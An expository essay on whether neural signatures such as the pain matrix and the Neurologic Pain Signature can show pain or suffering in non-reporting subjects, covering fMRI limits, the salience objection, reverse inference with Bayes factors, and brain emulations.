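# Neural signatures of pain and fear as evidence of suffering

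## What would it take for brain activity to be evidence of suffering?

A neural signature of pain or fear is a pattern of brain activity that researchers use to try to tell whether someone is in pain or afraid without asking them. To find these patterns, they scan the brains of healthy volunteers who receive painful heat or look at frightening pictures and rate what they feel. The best known is the Neurologic Pain Signature of 2013, a formula that turns a brain scan into a single score predicting how intense the pain from a hot stimulus was.

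A brain-based pain score adds little when a volunteer can describe their pain. It would matter for people who cannot, such as newborn infants, people with advanced dementia, and patients who lie awake after a brain injury but show no sign of awareness. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definition of pain is standard, rewrote that definition in 2020 with such people in mind. The central change, according to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, was to drop wording that relied on a person's ability to describe the experience. The new version also includes a note that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or any other animal. When someone cannot report pain, brain activity is one of the few things left to examine.

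Computer models of brains are a newer case of something that cannot tell us what, if anything, it feels. In September 2026, after the release of a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, and one Reddit user suggested that somebody was torturing a virtual fly. Patrick Mineault, who writes on neuroscience and AI, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) pointed out that most of the demos whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. That is a good reason to doubt that these demos reproduce much of a fly, but it gives no method for judging the next model, which may reproduce more. Researchers can read every neuron in such a model at every instant, but it is hard to know what the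 readings would mean.

### Nociception, pain and suffering

Touching a hot pan causes four things that people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. *Nociception* is the nervous system's detection and processing of actual or threatened tissue damage, and it can occur without any feeling. For example, a cook may cut a finger and feel nothing until he sees the blood a minute later. *Pain intensity* is how strong the felt pain is, and *pain unpleasantness* is how much it bothers the person. A child who keeps wiggling a loose tooth feels a definite ache but hardly minds it. *Suffering* is experience that is unpleasant for its subject and bad to cause. The burn of a hot curry is somewhat unpleasant, but it isn't suffering in this sense, because the diner wants it and the cook did him no harm by adding the chili.

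People can also suffer without pain, as in grief. Fear, too, can occur with or without suffering. Someone who pays to ride a roller coaster may be afraid without suffering, while someone waiting a week for a biopsy result may suffer from fear the whole time.

The IASP's notes treat nociception and pain as different phenomena and warn against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists fibromyalgia, chronic migraine and chronic low-back pain as conditions in which people may hurt without demonstrable bodily damage. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the IASP ties pain to tissue damage and then allows pain without it. They would rather link pain to nociception. Whichever definition is right, a marker that registered only incoming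 damage signals would indicate pain too early in some cases and could miss many patients with these conditions.

The line between intensity and unpleasantness is more contentious. The IASP defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience", so an ache that was not at all unpleasant would not be pain. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* defends that position against the observation that people sometimes value or even enjoy pain. It argues, for example, that a penance redeems only because it hurts. The only counterexample the paper accepts is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients recognize a stimulus as painful but do not mind it.

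Experimenters can ask for separate ratings and see whether they diverge without first settling the verbal question. *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering* argues for adding a third scale, for pain-related suffering, to the usual two. The pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall had complained that the word "unpleasant" leaves out the "misery, anguish, desperation, and urgency" of some pain. The paper also suggests that the extremely high pain ratings clinicians often see may partly reflect suffering, which patients can't rate separately on the usual forms.

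*Pain and the Triple Network Model* (De Ridder, Vanneste and colleagues, 2022) assigns these components to different pathways in the brain. It describes a lateral pathway through the somatosensory cortex, which carries where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or aches, and a medial pathway through the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which carries how bad it feels. The paper calls the medial pathway the "suffering" pathway, though this is closer to unpleasantness as defined above. As evidence that this pathway plays a causal role, it cites cingulotomies, operations on the cingulate cortex that interfere with negative emotion. But it also notes that the medial pathway overlaps with the brain's salience network, which responds to anything that matters for behavior, whether or not it hurts. Activity in the medial pathway is therefore not enough to show that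 something feels bad.

### What the scanner records

Most of the markers come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen rather than nerve impulses. Working neurons use oxygen, and nearby blood vessels respond by widening. More fresh blood arrives than the tissue needs, so the share of hemoglobin that has given up its oxygen falls, and the scanner registers that fall as a rise in the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured blood flow, oxygen use and the BOLD signal in forty people doing calculations. Where the signal rose, it rose by 0.37 percent, while blood flow rose by 6.5 percent and oxygen use by 3.1 percent. The signal takes four to five seconds after the stimulus to peak, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging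 to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, and studies usually record it in voxels, cubes of tissue several millimeters wide. Within a voxel, the signal follows the input that neurons receive and process locally more closely than the impulses they send on, as *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* explains.

Better scanners will not remove all of this indirectness. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis attributed the limits of fMRI to the brain's circuitry (excerpted in MindBlog, 2008). The signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. It also cannot easily separate task-specific processing from neuromodulation, the slow and diffuse chemical adjustment that comes with arousal and attention. This is a problem for a marker of pain, since pain is arousing and hard to ignore.

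A more recent dispute is about whether a rise in the BOLD signal means a rise in oxygen use. Epp and colleagues found that oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant BOLD change. This can happen because the signal's direction depends on how much blood flow changes relative to oxygen use. In the standard model they applied, a 23 percent rise in oxygen use with only a 5 percent rise in flow would make the BOLD signal fall by 1.3 percent. A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of the conflict to noise. After allowing for variation between participants, the reanalysis could not classify 77.2 percent of voxels either way. In the voxels it could classify, rises in BOLD mostly went with rises in metabolism. eLife judged the case convincing,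 though one of its reviewers pointed out that failing to classify a voxel is not evidence that its BOLD signal and metabolism agree.

In the reanalysis too, disagreement was considerably more common for falls in the BOLD signal than for rises. *Task-evoked deactivations*, which measured glucose use instead of oxygen, found that glucose use rose during a demanding task in regions where BOLD stayed flat or dropped. A rise in BOLD is therefore a fair sign that cortex is working harder, but a fall is a poor sign that it is working less. This makes a marker that counts falls as well as rises less reliable.

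### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose researchers have a marker and count a scan as showing pain when the marker is above a set threshold. The test's *sensitivity* is the share of painful trials it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of painless trials it leaves unflagged. The numbers below are invented, and they compare 100 painful trials with each of two sets of 100 painless ones.

| Trials | Flagged as pain | Not flagged | Result |
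|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with painful heat | 90 | 10 | Sensitivity 90% |
| 100 painless: mild warmth | 5 | 95 | Specificity 95% |
| 100 painless: a loud bang | 40 | 60 | Specificity 60% |

The last two rows use the same test with different comparison trials. A researcher who compares painful heat with mild warmth can truthfully report a specificity of 95 percent, while one who uses loud bangs can truthfully report 60 percent. With warmth, 90 of the 95 flags are correct. With bangs, 90 of 130 are correct, so nearly a third are false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more of the painful trials. A specificity figure is of little use without a description of the comparison trials. Mild warmth is easy to distinguish from painful heat because it is not only painless but also faint, unsurprising and easy to ignore.

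A test for suffering has to pass a harder comparison than a test for pain. It should not flag experiences that hurt but are not bad to cause, such as a loose tooth or a hot curry. A test that flags these experiences might still be an excellent test for pain.

To calculate the test's sensitivity and specificity, researchers also have to sort the trials into painful and painless. With volunteers, they use the volunteers' own ratings. Infants and unresponsive patients can't give ratings, so researchers can't calculate the figures in the same way for the people for whom the test would be most useful. They have to assume that the figures from people who can report their pain also apply to those who can't.

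### Simulations and emulations

The evidence is hardest to carry over when the brain is a computer model, and how hard depends on the kind of model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as a brain, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An *emulation* produces the same outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

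Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a model that has learned when people write "that hurts" can produce the words at the right moments whatever is happening inside it. There is no reason to expect its internal activity to resemble a brain's, so a marker developed on brains can't be applied to it. An emulation is supposed to reproduce the brain activity that produces the words as well as the words themselves.

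The same researchers list the minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation on the accompanying website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, and include a diversity of cell types. It must also represent each neuron at least as a single point that integrates its inputs, and run at the timescale of nerve impulses. Meeting these requirements does not make an emulation faithful, because faithfulness is measured separately, by how well the model's predictions match a biological brain. Zanichelli and colleagues leave questions of consciousness aside.

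In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. That is roughly 90 percent of an adult fly's neurons, which the website puts at about 140,000. The model therefore comes close to the written report's 90 percent threshold for a "whole brain" but falls short of the website's 95 percent. *Un experimento revolucionario*, in Cuarto Poder, reports that the model sorts neurons only into excitatory and inhibitory ones, cannot form long-term memories because it has no plasticity, and drives the body through ready-made movement patterns because the original scan did not include the motor neurons. Given these limits, "emulation" is a generous term for it. (Philip Shiu, one of the emulation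 report's five authors, holds equity in Eon.) An emulation of a human brain is much further off, likely a few decades according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

### Three demands on a marker

A brain marker is evidence of suffering in a being that cannot report its feelings only if the marker distinguishes pain or fear from other arousing states. Surprise, effort and loud noise all draw attention and raise arousal, and both affect the BOLD signal. A marker that responds to them as it does to pain shows only that the subject is attentive or aroused.

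To be evidence of suffering, brain activity also has to track how bad an experience feels. *Pain and the emotional brain* found that cortical responses were more tightly related to people's ratings of a pain's unpleasantness than to their ratings of its intensity. But intensity and unpleasantness rise together for most stimuli, so the most informative cases are those where they differ. A marker could distinguish pain from loud bangs perfectly and still respond to pain in someone who no longer minds it, or fail to respond in someone who is grieving.

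A neural marker of suffering also has to indicate the same thing in a different kind of brain. An infant's cortex is immature, and an injured one may have lost whole regions. A simulated brain has no blood, so a researcher would have to calculate the BOLD signal its neurons would have produced before applying a marker built on scans. Current models also mostly omit neuromodulation, which strongly affects the real signal. Because of such differences, two brains' scores could match or differ whether or not the same process produced them.

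The next sections cover these demands in order, starting with whether the regions that regularly respond to painful stimuli are responding to the pain or to anything that captures attention.

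## Is the "pain matrix" a response to pain or to anything that captures attention?

Researchers call the brain regions that regularly respond to painful stimuli the "pain matrix". It usually includes the thalamus, which relays signals from the body to the cortex; the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices, which process touch; the insula, which is folded deep into the side of the brain; and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface between the hemispheres. Some researchers have treated activity in these regions as proof that a person is in pain, and such scans have served as medico-legal evidence. This is reasonable only if the regions respond to pain itself rather than to anything that captures attention.

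### From the neuromatrix to the pain matrix

The term "pain matrix" goes back to Ronald Melzack, who in 1989 proposed a "neuromatrix", a network spread across much of the brain whose activity gives rise to perceptions. *Pain suffering and the self* recounts that he was trying to explain phantom limb pain. People can feel pain in an arm or leg they no longer have, and anesthetics may not relieve it. This makes sense if the network can become active without any signal from the limb.

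Pain was only one of the perceptions that Melzack's network could produce. Later researchers added the word "pain" to its name, and Mouraux, Diukova and colleagues (2011), in *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the "pain matrix"*, argue that this also changed the theory. In one version, the pattern of activity across all the regions is specific to pain, though no single region is. In another, each region handles a different part of the experience, much like the lateral and medial pathways that De Ridder and colleagues describe.

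The pain matrix was persuasive partly because studies kept finding the same regions. *Functional reorganisation in chronic pain and neural correlates of pain sensitisation*, a meta-analysis of 266 fMRI studies of pain applied to the skin, found all of these regions in healthy volunteers. The left and right posterior insula were the most consistent, but even they each appeared in only about 66 percent of studies.

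Second, the response grows with the pain. Volunteers usually show more activity in these regions when they rate a stimulus as more painful, and distracting them can lower both the ratings and the activity. The recent paper *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* reports that activity in several regions, including the insula, somatosensory cortex and cingulate cortex, rose with participants' pain ratings.

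### The salience objection

Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues, in *The Pain Matrix Reloaded*, argue that salience explains both observations equally well. A stimulus is salient when it stands out from its surroundings and captures attention, whichever sense it comes through. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Painful stimuli are almost always salient, and a more painful stimulus is usually a more salient one.
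2. A network that responded to salience would therefore respond to painful stimuli regularly, and more strongly the more they hurt.
3. So neither observation can tell us whether the network responds to pain or to salience.
4. When experimenters separate the two, the response follows the salience.
5. Activity in the network is therefore not evidence of pain in particular.

Pain is clearly salient, so most of the dispute is about whether the response follows salience when one changes without the other. Legrain and colleagues propose that the network detects events that might threaten the body, turns attention toward them and prepares a reaction. They don't deny that these regions contribute to pain. If they are right, many arguments that rely on the pain matrix fail. For example, some researchers have concluded that empathy re-creates another person's pain, because the same regions respond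 when people watch someone else in pain. The sight of someone being hurt is also very salient, so salience could explain that response.

### Comparing pain with touch, sound and light

Mouraux and colleagues scanned fourteen volunteers while giving them four kinds of brief stimulus in an unpredictable order. A laser pulse to the right foot felt like a painful pinprick. The others were a painless electrical pulse to the ankle, a loud tone, and a bright white disk that flashed above the foot. Each volunteer received each stimulus 32 times and rated how strongly it captured their attention. The laser averaged 6.1 and the other three between 5.0 and 5.2. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of fourteen people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

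All four stimuli activated the thalamus, the secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate. The part of the primary somatosensory cortex that represents the foot responded to the laser and the electrical pulse, but not to the tone or the disk. Only small, scattered patches responded to the laser alone. Most of them lay at the edges of areas that responded to all four stimuli, where responses are weak and a slight difference in strength can determine which responses pass the statistical threshold.

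On average, the laser evoked a larger response than the other stimuli in the insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate. But when volunteers found the laser less salient than the other stimuli, it evoked a smaller response. Across all four kinds of stimulus, salience ratings accounted for 50 percent of the variance in the anterior cingulate's response and for 38 to 47 percent in the secondary somatosensory cortex and the insula. Mouraux and Iannetti (2009), in *Nociceptive laser-evoked brain potentials do not reflect nociceptive-specific neural activity*, had already found that responses correlated with salience in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The remaining variance may be noise, but part of it could be a response to pain.

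The shared activity might also have arisen because volunteers knew that a painful pulse could come at any moment and braced for it throughout, so that even a tone set off pain-related activity. Mouraux and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with sounds only. Seventy percent of the sounds were the same tone. The rest were either a higher tone, to which volunteers had to respond by pressing a button, or an odd noise such as a whistle. The rare sounds activated largely the same network as before, without any prospect of pain. The insula showed a clear extra response only to the tones that required a button press, which suggests that relevance to a task matters there as well as surprise.

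The result for the cingulate cortex is the most directly relevant to suffering, because many researchers think this region registers how bad a pain feels. Mouraux and colleagues point out that most scans of people in pain show activity in the middle of the cingulate, which other research links to orienting attention. An earlier proposal places the emotional reaction to pain further forward. Activity in the middle cingulate may therefore be poor evidence of unpleasantness, even when the stimulus hurts.

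fMRI is too slow to separate events that follow one another within a fraction of a second, so a response to pain could precede or follow the response to salience without anyone noticing. Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016), in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific*, avoided this by recording directly from inside the brain. Their participants were six patients who had electrodes in place so that doctors could evaluate their epilepsy, with 47 contacts in the insula between them. The patients received laser pulses to the hand, vibrations to the fingertip, tones and flashes of light. They rated all four as equally intense, though only the laser hurt.

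All four kinds of stimulus evoked a large wave with two peaks, at the same places in the insula. The first peak came 184 milliseconds after the laser, compared with 113 after the vibration. The slower nerve fibers that carry signals of tissue damage would explain the delay. Liberati and colleagues then used an algorithm to split the recordings into components with different sources. Components common to all four stimuli explained 88 percent of the first peak of the pain response and 95 percent of the second. They found a little activity specific to touch, painful or not, but no component specific to pain.

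These are the best figures available for how much of the pain response is shared, but the algorithm can separate two processes only if they are distributed differently across the electrode contacts. If neurons that respond only to pain were spread evenly among the others, the algorithm would count their activity as part of the common response. Besides the large waves, the insula also produces fast rhythms called gamma oscillations. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* cites recordings in which these increased after painful heat but not after harmless stimuli.

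### When the brain response and the pain come apart

Iannetti, Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Determinants of Laser-Evoked EEG Responses*, made a painful stimulus less salient, but no less painful, by repeating it. They gave volunteers three identical laser pulses, one second apart, at each of four intensities. After the first pulse, the EEG response was larger when the volunteers felt more pain. After the second and third, the response was much smaller, even though the pulses hurt as much as before.

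In *Stimulus Novelty, and Not Neural Refractoriness, Explains the Repetition Suppression*, Wang, Mouraux and colleagues (2010) attribute the drop in response to a repeated pulse to the loss of novelty, not to neurons that had yet to recover from the first pulse. *Novelty is not enough* (2013) tested sudden changes in the intensity of a repeated pulse and concluded that salience matters rather than novelty as such.

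Legrain and colleagues describe other cases in which the brain response did not increase with pain. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues, a visual signal announced each laser pulse. A longer wait made the pulse hurt more but did not change the size of the EEG response. The response was larger when volunteers couldn't predict how long the wait would be. Tiede and colleagues found that a lack of sleep weakened the brain response but tended to make the pain worse.

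Most of these results come from EEG, which mainly picks up the burst of synchronized activity just after a stimulus. Other activity in the same regions may still track the pain without EEG detecting it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against using this response to measure pain than against the idea that these regions produce pain.

Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals*, scanned two people born unable to feel pain and four people of similar age who could feel it, while pricking their right hands. The controls rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average, Health Imaging reports, and the other two reported none. The pricks activated the pain matrix in both groups.

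The study tested only two pain-free people. One clear case is enough to show that the pattern can occur without pain, but two are far too few to show that pain adds nothing to it. In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, Tor Wager, whose group built the Neurologic Pain Signature, said the study should have measured how much activity rose in the controls as the stimulus became more painful, and then compared that rise with the change in the pain-free participants. If their condition interrupts the pain signal before it reaches the brain, the pinprick reached them as an ordinary touch, and the experiment mainly confirms that a salient touch activates these regions.

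According to the University of Reading's announcement of the study, it would be "misguided" to use brain scans to inform diagnosis or drug discovery in pain management. Scans of six people can't support such a broad conclusion, but they are a good reason not to treat activity in these regions as proof of pain.

### Does any part of the brain prefer pain?

Even if the network as a whole responds to salience, some smaller part of it may respond mainly to pain. The insula is an obvious candidate, because electrical stimulation there can cause pain. *"First pain" in humans* cites a study in which stimulation was painful at 17 of 93 sites in fourteen patients. Liberati and colleagues reply that stimulation is just as likely to cause painless tingling or warmth, and that a study of 24 patients with strokes involving the insula found no measurable change in pain thresholds.

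Segerdahl, Mezue and colleagues (2015) argued in *The dorsal posterior insula subserves a fundamental role in human pain* that this region, the upper rear part of the insula, is fundamental to pain. They used capsaicin, the compound that makes chilies hot, to cause seventeen volunteers pain that rose and fell over nearly two hours, and they measured blood flow in the brain with a method suited to slow changes. A cooling water bottle relieved the volunteers' pain partway through, according to Technology Networks' *'Ouch zone' in the brain identified*. The dorsal posterior insula was the only region where blood flow followed their pain ratings up and down.

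Davis, Bushnell and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence against pain specificity in the dorsal posterior insula*, objected that the study had not directly compared the pain with an equally salient painless stimulus and had used only a short control scan with a vibration. They also doubted that the activity was in the insula. In one standard brain atlas, its peak has a 63 percent chance of lying in the parietal operculum, the neighboring cortex that contains the secondary somatosensory area, and only a 31 percent chance of lying in the insula. They added that some patients still feel pain after damage to the insula, or even after losing the whole hemisphere opposite the painful side of the body.

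In their reply, *The dorsal posterior insula is not an island in pain* (2015), Segerdahl and colleagues denied claiming to have found a single pain center. They corrected the number of people in the control scan from seven to twelve and ran the missing comparison between pain and vibration. Each group had twelve people, and both stimuli had an average intensity of 3 out of 10. Blood flow in the dorsal posterior insula followed the intensity of the pain more closely than the intensity of the vibration.

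This meets the demand for a direct comparison, but a mild vibration is a weak test of salience. Segerdahl and colleagues had first tried harmless warmth, but volunteers soon barely noticed it. Painless stimuli that hold people's attention for as long as pain does are hard to find. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* later offered some support from a more demanding comparison, since breathlessness, which is hard to ignore, did not activate the dorsal posterior insula either. The two sides hardly disagree on the larger question, as both hold that pain arises from activity across many regions, which is close to what Melzack originally proposed.

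The evidence for the parietal operculum is stronger. Horing, Sprenger and Büchel (2019), in *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience*, gave volunteers heat and sound at six intensities each, three of them above the point where the heat became painful or the sound unpleasant. To compare heat and sound that were about equally arousing, they measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, and analyzed 26 volunteers whose skin responded about equally to both. They counted a brain region as responding preferentially to pain only if its response was stronger for painful heat than for either harmless heat or unpleasant sound, and also rose more steeply with the volunteers' ratings for painful heat than for either of the other two. In and around the insula, only the rear part of the parietal operculum met these conditions.

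The volunteers rated the sounds about 13 points higher than the heat on a 100-point scale, so the operculum's stronger response to heat does not simply reflect greater perceived intensity. *Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli* found that the operculum also responded more to pain than to equally intense touch, and *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* found it active during both pressure pain and heat pain.

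Horing and colleagues found no region that responded to both heat and sound, which is hard to reconcile with the large overlap that Mouraux and colleagues reported. The timing of the stimuli may explain the difference. Mouraux and colleagues used stimuli that lasted a tenth of a second or less and arrived without warning in an unpredictable order. In Horing's experiment, a signal announced each stimulus, heat and sound always alternated, and each lasted at least eight seconds. Sudden stimuli probably evoke a strong orienting response in much of the brain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* suggests that such a response could hide a smaller one specific to pain.

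Even so, a region that responds more strongly to pain may not respond only to pain. If, to use invented numbers, the operculum's activity rises by 2 units for each point of pain and by 1 unit for each point of painless touch, a reading of 6 could come from moderate pain, rated 3, or from very intense touch, rated 6. Researchers can tell which it was from a volunteer's ratings. A doctor who pinches an unresponsive patient knows the stimulus but not how the patient experiences it, so the same reading would remain ambiguous.

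### What overlapping activity can hide

Pain and a loud tone may activate the same region without activating the same neurons. The voxels in the main experiment by Mouraux and colleagues measured about 3 by 3 by 3.5 millimeters, and the analysis blurred them further. Segerdahl and colleagues note that a single cluster of activity can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the scan can't show whether the same ones respond to both.

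Mouraux and colleagues accept this point. In the primary somatosensory cortex of monkeys, neurons that respond only to harmful stimuli are scattered among neurons that respond to both harmful and harmless ones. The less selective neurons are more numerous and fire faster after a harmful stimulus, so they probably produce most of the BOLD signal. If the experience of pain depends on the selective neurons, a scan could show nearly complete overlap between pain and touch without detecting the neurons that distinguish them.

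Researchers can also lose information at a larger scale, when they ask only whether each voxel responded. The table below gives invented responses for four neighboring voxels.

| Stimulus | Voxel A | Voxel B | Voxel C | Voxel D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Loud tone | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Both stimuli activate all four voxels, and the average response is the same. An analysis that looks for shared activity would therefore classify the whole area as responding to both. But if we add the values for A and C and subtract those for B and D, the heat scores 4 and the tone scores −4, so the two patterns are easy to distinguish.

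We can't safely infer pain from activity in the insula or the cingulate, because a scan that shows only which regions are active can't distinguish pain from a loud tone. But Wager may still be right that certain patterns of activity within the pain matrix are specific to pain, even if the areas themselves are not.

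## When can a feeling be inferred from brain activity?

A doctor who sees activity in the insula and concludes that the patient is in pain is reasoning backwards, from an effect to one of its possible causes. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this *reverse inference* and describes an "epidemic" of it in brain imaging. Applied to pain, the argument runs roughly as follows:

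1. In earlier studies, the insula was active when people were in pain.
2. In this scan, the insula is active.
3. Therefore, this person is in pain.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the first premise does not rule out other causes of the activity. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid if the insula were active only when people were in pain, but the experiments with tones and flashes of light suggest that it is also active when they are not.

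Researchers also reason this way about subjects who can't report their feelings. Poldrack cites an fMRI study that found more activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, when mother rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2019) traces the conclusion that minimally conscious patients can feel pain to the same kind of reasoning.

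### From fallacy to probability

An argument that does not prove its conclusion can still make it more likely. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, tells us by how much. If *A* stands for activity in some brain region, the rule is:

$$P(\text{pain} \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid \text{pain})\,P(\text{pain})}{P(A \mid \text{pain})\,P(\text{pain}) + P(A \mid \text{no pain})\,P(\text{no pain})}$$

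The left side is the *posterior*, the probability that the person is in pain given that the region is active. P(pain) is the *prior*, the probability of pain before anyone looked at the scan, and P(no pain) is one minus the prior. The other two terms are the *likelihoods*. P(A | pain) is how often the region is active when people are in pain, and P(A | no pain) is how often it is active when they are not. If we treat activity in the region as a test for pain, the first is the test's sensitivity and the second is one minus its specificity.

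The probability of brain activity given pain, P(A | pain), is easy to confuse with the probability of pain given that activity, P(pain | A). Poldrack illustrates the difference with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, is cloudy on 30 percent, and never rains without clouds. The probability of clouds given rain is then 100 percent, but the probability of rain given clouds is 67 percent, because a third of cloudy days stay dry.

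For pain, we can take a prior from Neurosynth, a database that automatically collects the brain coordinates and words in published fMRI studies. Liang and colleagues report that 224 of the 4,393 studies (5.1 percent) in the version used for the Neurologic Pain Signature counted as pain studies, because they used the word "pain" often enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a region is active in 60 percent of the pain studies and 15 percent of the others. It would then be active in about 134 pain studies and 625 others, so about 18 percent of the studies with activity in the region would be about pain. Activity there would more than triple the probability that a study is about pain, but the study would still probably be about something else.

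If we start from 50 percent instead, the same activity raises the probability of pain to 80 percent. In both cases, the activity multiplies the odds of pain by four, because it is four times as common in pain studies as in the others. This ratio is called the *Bayes factor*. The table shows how the final probability of pain depends on the prior, for a region with a Bayes factor of 4 and a more selective one with a Bayes factor of 10.

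| Probability of pain before the scan | After activity, Bayes factor 4 | After activity, Bayes factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 5.1% | 18% | 35% |
| 50% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Over this range, the choice of prior matters far more than the choice of region. To raise the probability from 5.1 percent to 80 percent by selectivity alone, we would need a Bayes factor of about 74. A region active in 60 percent of pain studies would have to be active in fewer than 1 percent of all other studies.

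Activity in a brain region can be weak evidence of a mental process even when researchers have long associated the two. Poldrack calculated the Bayes factor for Broca's area and language from a database of imaging results. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that did not. This gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which raises a prior probability of 50 percent to 69 percent. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and a factor above 10 is strong evidence. The factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide. If smaller regions also give stronger evidence for pain, activity somewhere in the insula, a large region, is weaker evidence than activity at a particular point in it.

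### The dispute over the anterior cingulate

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, set out to avoid this fallacy. The dorsal anterior cingulate is part of the region that many researchers link to the unpleasantness of pain. Studies of pain, mental effort, conflicting responses and salience all report activity there, so the activity seems to reveal little about which process is taking place. They therefore used Neurosynth, which by then covered 10,903 studies, to infer the process from the activity. They tested how strongly activity at eight evenly spaced points was associated with the words "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". The association was statistically significant at seven points for "pain", at one for "conflict" and at none for the other two words. They concluded that pain is the only one of these processes that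 researchers can reliably infer from activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate.

In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, Tal Yarkoni (2015), who created Neurosynth, objected that the z-scores Lieberman and Eisenberger compared could not support this conclusion. A z-score measures how strong the evidence is that an association exists, so it can be high because the association is strong or because there are many studies. Yarkoni pointed out that a drug trial with 3,000 patients may produce a smaller p-value than a psychotherapy trial with 100, but that does not make the drug the better treatment.

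The larger problem is that we can't calculate the probability of pain from a z-score alone, because we also need a prior. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni (2015) calculated this probability with two priors. The first was the share of studies that used the word "pain", about 3.5 percent. With that prior, the probability of pain given activity peaked at 15 to 20 percent, in the posterior insula, and was no higher than 10 percent in most of the dorsal anterior cingulate. With a prior of 50 percent, the same data gave probabilities of roughly 70 to 90 percent. The word "motor" appeared in about 18 percent of studies. With the actual frequencies as priors, "motor" was a much better guess than "pain" throughout the dorsal anterior cingulate, even though its z-scores there were mostly lower.

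Neither prior is right for a patient. The 3.5 percent figure reflects how often researchers write about pain, which depends on their interests and on what they can do in a scanner. Neurosynth's website uses 50 percent for every word so that users can compare rare words with common ones. Lieberman and Eisenberger warned that, because of this convention, a value of 0.82 does not mean an 82 percent chance. But they still concluded that activity in the region was a reliable sign of pain, which did not follow.

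*Pain in the ACC?* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2016) gives a more direct estimate. The letter's ten signatories included Wager and Iannetti, who had disagreed about the pain-free volunteers. Wager and members of his laboratory chose one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain. They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 millimeters of it. Of these studies, 12 percent were about pain and half were about cognition. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* gives the share as 19 percent for attention, 12 percent each for emotion and memory, and 8 percent for language.

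Nearly the same evidence can produce a probability of 12 percent or one of around 80 percent, depending on the prior. A Bayes factor of a little under 4 raises a prior of 3.5 percent to a posterior of 12 percent. The same factor raises a prior of 50 percent to 79 percent. The comparison is rough because the 3.5 percent comes from counting words and the 12 percent from people reading abstracts. Still, it suggests that the two sides disagreed more about what it takes to infer pain from the region's activity than about what the region does.

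Lieberman and Eisenberger also compared pain with too few alternatives. Yarkoni shows that activity in the region is also associated with fear, reward and autonomic control (the regulation of heart rate and other automatic functions). In his direct comparisons of studies, pain activated parts of the region more often than emotion or touch did. He found no such difference between pain and salience, fear or autonomic control, but these comparisons used only a few hundred studies and could easily have been too small to detect one.

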